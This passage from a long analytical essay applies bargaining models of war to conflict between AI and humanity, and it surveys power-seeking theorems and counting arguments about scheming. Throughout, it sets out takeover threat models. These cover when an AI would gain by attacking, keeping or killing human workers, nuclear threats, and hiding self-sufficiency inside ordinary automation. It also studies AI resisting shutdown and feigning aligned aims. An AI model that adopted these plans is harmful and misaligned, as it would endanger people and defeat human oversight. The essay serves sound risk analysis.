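An AI's reason to keep factories intact might make people less safe, though. If the prospect of ruined factories is the only thing keeping it from violence, a weapon that spares them removes that restraint. Critics of the neutron bomb feared the same effect on governments. Some of what restrained governments in 1978 might also be missing. Carter was uncomfortable with the weapon, and the allies had to worry about their voters. A consequentialist planner might feel no discomfort, and it would consider public anger only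 as far as it affected its plans.

### The people who keep the machines running

If contamination would hurt a machine mainly because it needs human workers, killing those workers in some other way would hurt it too. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that murdered all humans would be committing suicide. It was responding to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides in a conflict can lose, so humanity's defeat would not mean that the AI had won.

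Fallout might be wasteful for a machine because AI systems need electricity from a grid that people run. Many parts of that grid can break, and people make the replacements. The specialized chips that AI systems use last only about five to seven years, and making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each stage has only a few key firms, scattered across the world. Much of their knowledge is held by engineers who learned it on the job, and other organizations have found it difficult to copy.

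An AI's need for human workers counts against clean killing as much as against nuclear war. An AI could leave every building standing and still have nobody to keep the power on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. An AI that had killed everyone would have even less help. While an AI depends on people, the clean methods that make sense for it are those that keep people alive and working, such as persuasion, payment or political control.

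AI Impacts considers several ways the AI might get these jobs done. It might work out how to do them all itself, but unless it had tried them, it would be staking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but most people have such hands and still find the skills hard to learn. The AI might practise first, but people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than one lying about its aims. It might force or persuade skilled workers to carry on until it could replace them, but it would then need many people in many countries to cooperate.

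Or the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources, so the usual argument that it would kill everyone would be much weaker. AI Impacts concedes that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do something similar.

One reader commented that the post makes no effort to look at the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. He agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long.

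The argument has two further limits. First, it applies only to a well-informed AI. One that overestimated its own skills could kill everyone and then stop working when the power failed. Second, it gives an AI reason to spare only a workforce, which is much smaller than humanity. Lee guesses that an AI that ran a whole society, using people only for physical tasks, would need tens of millions of them, around one per cent of the world's population or less. Those workers would need food, care and eventually successors, so the AI would have reason to keep more people alive than that. Lee also hopes that people would refuse to live like that. Even so, an AI's need for some people gives it little reason to spare all the others.

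### Waiting for robots

An AI could avoid depending on people by waiting until machines can do their work. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed the term "completely self-sufficient AI population" for a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

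Without people, AI systems would need robots to maintain their power supply and the buildings that housed their chips just to stay switched on. To grow, they would have to mine raw materials, make chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They would also have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran out. Cotra says that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they wiped out everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. RAND's study of extinction scenarios likewise finds that an AI would have to be able to manage without people.

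Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, puts his median at 50 years, and thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Part of their disagreement is over robots. Cotra and Lee agree that companies already make humanoid robots, but that they are not very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the robots mostly lack good enough minds, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee emphasizes the limits of their bodies more. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth buying. He also thinks that physical technology spreads more slowly than enthusiasts expect. Six years before the conversation,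 he had written that sidewalk delivery robots would soon be everywhere, and they still weren't.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how readily AI will replace workers' know-how. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on what chip workers know, because automating scarce skills would be profitable, and she expects future systems to be better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Lee wonders how much money there is in replacing the people in a chip factory if the routine work is already automated. He also points to niche jobs, such as climbing telephone poles or working at one particular mine in Chile, where a machine might do 99% of the work but still need a person there for the rest.

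Cotra's forecast weakens one of AI Impacts' main points, that an AI practising self-sufficiency would be easy to catch. She expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. An AI could then practise openly, while its developers tested it, paid for the robots and welcomed its successes. Cotra sensibly suggests watching for AI systems that take steps towards self-sufficiency, but such steps might be hard to tell apart from ordinary commercial automation.

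Waiting would still be risky for the AI, but if Cotra is roughly right, the wait might be short. In that case, the need for human labour would give an AI a reason to delay killing everyone, but it wouldn't protect people for long.

The case against fallout also weakens if the AI waits until it no longer needs people. While it depends on a large human workforce, contamination would do it serious harm, but so would any other method that kills the workers. Once it can do without them, it can kill people without cutting off its own power, and contamination would harm it much less because it has no workers to protect. It would still have reason to avoid the blast, fire and electromagnetic pulse, as well as any fallout too radioactive for its robots.

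An AI would have the most distinct reason to avoid fallout somewhere between these two stages. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while they still depended on people for important physical tasks. Such an AI might be willing to kill many people but need to keep certain others healthy. Fallout would be a poor choice for it because the wind could carry the contamination to the workers it needed. This reason concerns harm to people and has little to do with the argument about chips and factories.

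Contamination might matter to a fully self-sufficient AI in one case. Cotra speculates that AI systems might eventually run on microscopic machines similar to bacteria instead of today's chips. Nobody knows how such machines would cope with radiation. If they were as vulnerable as living cells, fallout could harm the AI for the same reason it harms us.

### Threats too wasteful to carry out

A weapon can be useful as a threat even if nobody would want to use it. If the other side gives in, the weapon destroys nothing, so the argument about waste does not apply in the same way. Christiano's weak AI, which might threaten people to make them back down, could have a use for nuclear weapons even if it badly needed what they would destroy.

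The strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to its limit in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He described an imaginary doomsday machine, a computer connected to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. If an enemy attacked the United States, the machine would set off the bombs automatically, and nobody could stop it. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014) explains that Kahn did not want anyone to build it. He invented it to show the absurdity of the view, held by most strategists at the time, that nuclear war would be instant, all-out and unstoppable.

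According to a Hudson Institute paper on Kahn, who helped found the institute, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine is frightening and inexorable, but Kahn rejected it because it was not controllable. In a passage quoted in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, he objects that a failure would kill too many people and kill them "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Replacing the machine's computer with human decision-makers would not satisfy him either. He doubted that NATO or the United States would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

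A consequentialist planner would have its own reason to dislike a device that acts automatically, because the device takes away the planner's choice when that choice matters most. But without one, people might not believe the planner's threat. If they knew that an AI depended on their power stations and technicians, they would have good reason to doubt that it would deliberately destroy them.

An AI that depends on people has a reason not to attack them, and its nuclear threats are therefore less credible. Threats from an AI that could manage without human workers and rebuild whatever a war destroyed would be easier to believe. People who defied a dependent AI's threats would still be taking a serious risk, because it might have misjudged how much it needed them, or its weapons might go off by accident.

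## When fighting beats a deal: models of war between AI and humanity

An AI that could beat humanity in a war might still do better by making a deal, because a war would destroy things that the two sides could have divided. States face the same problem. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most explanations of war give reasons why a leader might want to fight, but don't explain why the two sides fail to find a settlement that both would prefer.

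Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Otherwise each can pay $20 to fight, with a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so neither should accept less than $30. Any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight, and these splits make up the bargaining range. One person's share can fall anywhere between $30 and $70, so the range is $40 wide, which is the total they would have spent on the fight.

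The result assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over, or compensate each other with money or other concessions, which Fearon thinks states usually can. It also assumes that neither side enjoys gambling. An AI that preferred a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed half might reject every deal that humanity could accept. An AI that disliked risk would accept some deals even if war destroyed nothing and used no resources.

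### The arithmetic of a deal with an AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI, treating everything the two sides want as a single pot of resources. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a war and *d* the share of the pot that the war would destroy. The winner takes whatever is left, so war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humanity.

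If the AI has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original pot to it. An AI that already held more than that would prefer to keep its share. An AI that held nothing would prefer war to its present position even if its chances were poor, as long as losing left it no worse off. Both sides could still prefer a deal to war.

The AI should accept any share above *p*(1 − *d*). Humanity should agree to any deal that leaves it more than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so it would let the AI have at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). (Goldstein's paper omits the "1 −" at the start, which gives humanity's share instead of the AI's.) In the example, the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The width of the range always equals *d*, the share of the pot that war would destroy.

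If an AI used clean methods and war destroyed only 5% of the pot, war would be worth 0.475 to each side, and the range of acceptable deals would shrink to between 0.475 and 0.525. In this model, less destructive fighting leaves less room for a deal. Goldstein's paper does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the arithmetic. This result supports the fear of the neutron bomb's critics, and it means that an AI's preference for clean methods should not reassure anyone.

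Goldstein's *d* covers only losses to the shared pot, but people would also count their own deaths as a loss. Fearon's version of the model gives each side its own losses from war. Suppose that the AI still has a 50% chance of winning and would lose only 0.025 by fighting, while humanity would count its losses as 0.4. Both sides would then prefer a deal to war if it gave the AI between 0.475 and 0.9 of the pot. That range is wide only because people would give up so much to avoid war, and the AI would still refuse any share below 0.475.

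Such an AI might not have to use its weapons. Fearon shows that when both sides know the odds of winning and the costs of fighting, a side that can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand should ask for the most the other would concede. Here that is 0.9 of the pot, which the AI would get without a fight.

### Misjudged strength

Goldstein thinks war between AI and humanity is fairly likely despite the bargaining range, partly because the two sides might disagree about who would win. If both people in Fearon's example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 could give both that much.

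The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 55% chance of winning, but people put its chance at 45%. If war would destroy 20% of the pot, each side wants at least 0.44 of it, which leaves room for a deal. If war would destroy only 5%, each wants at least 0.5225, which adds up to more than the whole pot, so no deal is possible. In general, if war would destroy a share *d* of the pot, no deal is possible once the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds people's estimate by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That limit is 25 percentage points when war destroys 20% of the pot and just over 5 when it destroys 5%.

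Goldstein gives many reasons to expect large disagreements about who would win. Developers measure AI systems with tests, but nobody knows how to convert a multiple-choice score into a chance of winning a war. AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations, and there has never been a war between AI and humanity to learn from. People may also be overconfident. If they think of AI systems as tools that could never fight back, they will put their own chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

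The two sides could in principle compare what they know, but Fearon argues that they might not because each has a reason to mislead the other. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a weakness in human defences would have the same difficulty, because it could prove its strength only by showing people what to fix.

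Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, researching how AI systems reach their decisions, and running war games. He would also like AI systems to analyse evidence as people do, because he expects the two sides to draw different conclusions from the same facts. By Fearon's strict standard, two fully rational sides with the same information would agree, so this cause of disagreement requires at least one side to be less than fully rational.

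### Shifting power

A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds but expect them to change. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90% chance next year. The two sides have one pot to divide each year. A war this year would destroy 20% of both pots, and the winner would keep the rest. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 pots to humanity. If humanity waits, it can get at most 1.08 pots: all of this year's and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of next year's, because by then the AI could demand everything else. Humanity therefore does better by attacking now.

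Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humanity 70% of each pot. Humanity would get 1.4 instead of the 1.28 it could expect from a war, and the AI would get 0.6 instead of 0.32. But once the AI was strong, nothing would make it keep the deal. Fearon points out that the weakening side in such a case fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. The AI could foresee this and strike first.

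Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down and war to follow. Goldstein expects AI to produce such shifts because AI systems improve as developers train them with more computing power and data, their abilities sometimes jump suddenly, and they may eventually speed up the research that improves them. He proposes limiting how fast AI abilities grow.

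It might be hard to get an AI to agree to a deal, because some of the things the two sides would most want to bargain over are themselves sources of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker and could then expect worse terms in every later negotiation. People would face the same problem if they let the AI improve itself a little. Goldstein compares this to Israel's conflict over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would have had a decisive military advantage.

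An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. In Goldstein's version of the model, whichever side attacks first has a 60% chance of winning. If war would destroy 20% of what's at stake, each side needs at least 48% of the total to accept peace, so a deal is just possible. If war would destroy only 5%, each side needs 57%, and no deal can hold. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently thought that striking first was a great advantage, they did not reason this way. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other causes of war worse.

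### Missing focal points

Goldstein's remaining cause affects how far a war goes more than whether it starts, so it is the most relevant to mass-casualty weapons. Two enemies may both prefer a limited war to one in which each tries to destroy the other completely. Goldstein models this as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they cooperate, but each is safer not cooperating if the other might not. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's result and the second is humanity's.

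| | Humanity fights a total war | Humanity fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| AI fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the AI expects humanity to hold back, it should hold back too, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. If it expects total war, it should fight one, because 0.1 is more than 0. Humanity is in the same position, so with these numbers each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

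The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that people often solve such problems with a focal point, a conspicuous choice that they can settle on without an explicit agreement. If players win a prize for all naming the same positive number, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or a river can serve as a limit in this way, and so can the line between nuclear weapons and all others. Each side has a reason to stop there because it expects the other to do the same.

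Goldstein argues that many of these limits depend on similarity between the two sides. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that American forces should target an enemy's military and not its civilians, which would give the enemy a strong reason to spare American cities. That works only against an enemy with cities and civilians of its own. An AI might have neither, and it has no body for a biological weapon to infect. If it attacked people with such a weapon, they could not retaliate the same way, and it would know this. Limits on where the fighting takes place might also fail, because the data centres an AI runs on may be inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing other people.

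The argument is strongest for weapons that harm only living things, and fallout comes close to being one. Goldstein extends it to nuclear weapons in general, which he thinks may be no special threat to an AI that exists mainly in the cloud. This extension is less convincing, because a nuclear explosion could wreck the machines that make up the cloud. A limit on nuclear weapons could therefore protect both sides.

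People could also threaten something that an AI valued, even if it was nothing like a city. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that opponents publish price lists. In a conflict with AI, a list might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems bodies, or a territory such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. These measures might restore reciprocity, but an invented exchange rate between cities and computers is much less conspicuous than a coastline, and the two sides would have to agree on it beforehand.

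Fearon is sceptical that a stag hunt could cause a war, because two sides that both wanted to cooperate could say so. But talk might not be enough with the payoffs in Goldstein's table. An AI planning a total war gets 0.3 if humanity holds back and only 0.1 if it doesn't. The AI would therefore promise restraint whether or not it meant to keep the promise, and humanity would do the same.

### Rights that would make peace pay

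People might make peace more valuable instead of limiting a war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights. The proposal's purpose is to protect people, so it does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve moral concern.

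Under current law, AI systems are property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the government will back the company. The AI therefore has a reason to disable everyone who might help stop it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. As before, the AI's result is listed first.

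| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Both sides would prefer 3,000 each to 1,000 each, but neither can trust the other to hold back. Threatening the AI with punishment is useless, because it already expects people to destroy it.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be deleted would solve the problem. An AI with this right might be satisfied enough to obey, but everything it gained would come from people, who might later take it back. Whether the right could work also depends on the exact payoffs. If attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from rebelling, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. No version of the right would then work.

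Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could enforce that contract, but not a mutual promise never to attack, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. If every exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

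In the bargaining model, trade gives both sides more to lose from war, even when the weapons are clean. Suppose war would leave 95% of the pot intact, but peaceful trade would increase the pot by 20%. The two sides would then have 1.2 to divide in peace and 0.95 after a war, so the bargaining range is 0.25 wide instead of 0.05. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point. They acknowledge that the damage from war would do little to deter an AI whose weapons were cheap, fast and harmless to resources, but killing people would still end its trade with them. The loss of trade would deter an AI from killing its trading partners, but not from taking control and keeping them working on its own terms if it could.

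Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from people trading with other people, none of whom could expect to do without human labour altogether.

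The most serious difficulty for the proposal is that an AI might one day do every job better than people can. Salib and Goldstein reply that the AI could still gain by hiring people. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour saves money by paying an accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its machines, since people don't need chips to live. But this protection depends on which resource is scarce. If the AI were short of energy, which people do need, it would do better to take the energy and let them die.

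Cooperation also depends on neither side knowing when the trade will end. If both knew that human labour would become worthless on a certain date, each would expect the other to attack then, and would have a reason to attack just before. The same reasoning would then apply to each earlier date, back to the present. Salib and Goldstein state that cooperation in their model requires an indefinite number of exchanges, which they think is a plausible assumption.

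Their figure of 1,667 exchanges leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, for instance because they might never arrive. They say that including it would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed. With their numbers, that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange counts for even 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, so a surprise attack is better however many exchanges the AI expects. The numbers are only illustrative, and the discount per exchange might be tiny if an AI made many exchanges a day. Still, an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon would have good reason to discount heavily.

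Even if trade is worth more than a surprise attack, peace is not guaranteed, because the rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into another stag hunt, in which each side should still attack if it expects the other to. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, each side should hold back only if it is about 99.9% sure the other will, but if trade is worth 10,000, being 17% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous, and they argue that granting the rights would signal that people meant to cooperate. The danger would therefore be greatest at the beginning, before either side had much to lose.

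A more obvious objection is that an AI with money could buy computing power, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein accept that this would make some AI systems more dangerous. They answer that greater power leads to war only if winning becomes worth more than continued trade, and that courts could punish an AI with property because it would have something to lose. They would not give AI systems a right to privacy, or a right to copy or improve themselves. They also suggest that people could build a system that would destroy resources the AI valued if it took over, so that trade stayed in its interest for longer. This would widen the bargaining range by making war more wasteful, but an error could set off the system, as with Kahn's doomsday machine.

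### Which AI systems the models fit

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. The stronger systems would lose almost nothing by fighting, just as people lose almost nothing by stepping on an anthill and so don't negotiate with the ants. In the model, *p* would be almost 1 and *d* almost 0, and the AI would accept only a deal that gave it nearly the whole pot. Salib and Goldstein likewise say that rights would make no difference to an AI that strong. The models therefore apply to AI of intermediate power, the kind Christiano worried about.

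Treating AI and humanity as two players is also a simplification, because AI systems might compete with one another, and governments and companies certainly would. Goldstein argues that the AI systems would need only enough coordination to fight, and that the conflict could be a civil war within a state.

He also assumes that both sides mostly act rationally in pursuit of their goals. He calls this a worst case because war could then break out even if nobody made a mistake. But the assumption also means that the AI in his model compares war with every available deal and picks whichever it values more. If an AI doesn't choose that way, the width of the bargaining range may be a poor guide to what it will do.

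## Whether the argument assumes an unrealistic planner

The models of war and the argument about waste both describe a consequentialist planner. AI systems may never become one, and even an AI that came close to being one might lack some trait that the argument depends on.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true of an AI before it tried to seize power. He thinks that discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own, have been too vague. An AI could have some reason to seek power and better reasons not to, so we need to look at all its motives and options together. His conditions come to roughly this:

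- The AI acts on its plans. A language model might be able to write a good plan without any plan guiding what it does.
- It sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out.
- It has enough strategic awareness to see how it could gain power, and its search for plans turns up some that involve seizing it.
- It cares about the results of its actions, including results far enough ahead for the power to be of use.
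- It prefers an attempt to seize power to its best peaceful option, after allowing for the risk of failure and for anything it would dislike doing on the way.

The argument about mass-casualty weapons also requires that the AI have no strong objection to killing people.

### When an assumption fails

A short time horizon removes most of the reason to seize power. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has a coding task due in ten minutes. Hacking into other computers might help, but there may not be time. He sees no strong commercial case for AI systems that plan over unlimited periods, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short for a large grab for resources to help. But other tasks, such as helping a company grow, take years. A long horizon could also appear by accident. An AI that learned to value harmlessness might take this to mean minimizing harm into the distant future.

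An aim limited to one task can have the same effect. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the milk. Bostrom's AI that wanted 32 paperclips also had a limited goal, but it was in no hurry, so it lost nothing by acquiring more resources. A modest goal therefore protects people only if acquiring more resources would set back that goal.

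Inhibitions could restrain even an AI that plans far ahead and wants a great deal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Power may be useful for many goals even if few agents pursue it, and an agent may pursue some power without wanting to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires AI systems to go that far, and that the leading arguments don't establish that they would. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

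We can add an inhibition against mass killing to Shulman's formula for when an AI should attack. In the earlier example, winning was worth 100 to the AI, losing 0 and cooperating 40. Now suppose the AI counts mass killing as a loss of 70, whether or not it wins. A takeover by mass killing is then worth at most 30, which is less than cooperating, so the AI should never attempt one. But suppose it could also use a nonviolent method, such as political manipulation, that it counts as a loss of only 10. It should try that if its chance of success is above 50%, because at 50% the attempt is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, the same as cooperating. The AI can therefore still have reason to take over even when its inhibition rules out mass killing. Carlsmith likewise expects an overwhelmingly powerful AI to have so many routes to takeover that it could probably find one its inhibitions allowed.

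A risk-averse AI needs a higher chance of success to justify attacking. Suppose cooperation would give it a quarter of the world's resources, a successful takeover would give it everything, and a failed one nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 25%. If it values them by their square root, each addition matters less than the one before. A quarter of the resources is then worth half as much to it as the whole, so it needs a chance above 50%. A risk-averse AI may still prefer to attack, however, because waiting carries risks too.

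An AI with inconsistent aims might start a plan and then drop it. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving up at each step, it would finish a thousand-step plan about 37% of the time. Omohundro expected advanced systems to repair such flaws. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that optimization would turn every capable agent into an expected-utility maximizer. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, even a perfectly rational AI might let its aims change halfway through a takeover.

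### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known attempt to express instrumental convergence mathematically is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Turner and colleagues study an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives a number for each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time. They wanted to know what the optimal policies for different reward functions have in common.

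They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. To measure it, they take the reward an agent could get from a given state onwards if it acted optimally, and average this over many reward functions. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, where the reward is 1/2 on average. An agent in a room with two states can settle in the better one, where the reward is 2/3 on average, so the room gives it more power than shutdown does.

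The main results come from shuffling the same rewards among the states. If there are three final states with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and one of the states is shutdown, there are six ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them. With a hundred final states, each with a different reward, shutdown would be best in 1% of the arrangements, and an agent that looked far enough ahead would avoid it in the rest. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives has thousands of other possible futures. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

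Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems leave many questions open. The theorems cover only optimal policies, and the policies that AI systems learn in complex environments are rarely optimal. They also depend on the agent looking ahead. When an agent cares only about its next state, and every state's reward comes from the same random process, the larger room is no more attractive than the smaller one. Even for an agent that looks ahead, seeking power is not always the best choice. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is better for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

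Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They say that nobody yet understands formally when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. An agent could also want power in this sense to help people. The theorems aren't about killing, so several further premises would be needed to conclude that an AI would use a mass-casualty weapon.

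Thorstad tests the reasoning by imagining Dreamland in place of the shutdown state. Dreamland is a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If it is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Perhaps most AI systems would then count sheep forever, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or perhaps an intelligent AI would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. In that case, we could predict little about its behavior from the number of states, and we couldn't infer that it would resist shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

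### Counting possible goals

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that in a single choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. When there are more acts, or a series of choices, he finds that the AI is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to keep more choices open for later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

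These biases don't make mass killing likely. An attempt to exterminate humanity might leave much to chance, because the result would depend on how people responded. A world without people might also contain fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. A bias towards having more choices can even favour risking death. Gallow imagines an AI that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Random desires will often favour the roulette, because more choices lie beyond it. He warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

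This analysis of single choices leaves out a central part of Bostrom's argument, that an agent gains something now to use it later. The results about series of choices are more relevant, and they do support a preference for keeping options open. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but may not help much with prediction. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. Money might be more useful than allies to one agent and less useful to another. Prediction becomes easier if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal. This is a problem for the argument about weapons, because deliberate killing is most plausible for an AI of intermediate power, whose behavior is harder to predict.

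Other critics deny that an AI's goals would resemble a random draw. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but he doesn't think he came close to having it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to rearrange the numbers so that a crime ranks highest, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. His upbringing didn't arrange his values at random, and an AI's training wouldn't either.

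*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope for AI Optimists, makes this case in most detail. It concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. One argument for expecting scheming is that a schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, while an honest system needs a fairly specific one. Possible schemers would therefore far outnumber possible honest systems, so training would probably produce a schemer.

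Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, but the network learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately made networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else, but ordinary training doesn't tend to produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

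The idea of a random goal is also a problem, because "random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the choice is made. The 2026 post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a line is drawn across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if the line's two ends are chosen at random, 1/2 if a random point is chosen along a radius and the line is drawn through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. In the comments, the post's author adds an example from biology. Only a tiny fraction of all the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, but evolution has produced legs many times.

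A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out a weakness in the comparison with arithmetic. A network that can't add gets sums wrong in training, but a schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal was, so success in training doesn't rule out scheming. Another commenter recalls an agent that learned to go to the spot where a coin always lay, rather than to the coin itself. Randomizing the coin's position in a few per cent of the training runs was enough to fix the mistake. Developers can't fix a mistake about world takeover in the same way, because they can't safely give an AI real chances to take over and see what it does.

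These criticisms show that a count of possible goals can't support confidence in disaster. They don't show that training will produce good goals, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* still treats such counts as some evidence. Thorstad is more reassured by language models' understanding of morality. He asked GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of how an AI with real power would act.

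### Compromise while power grows slowly

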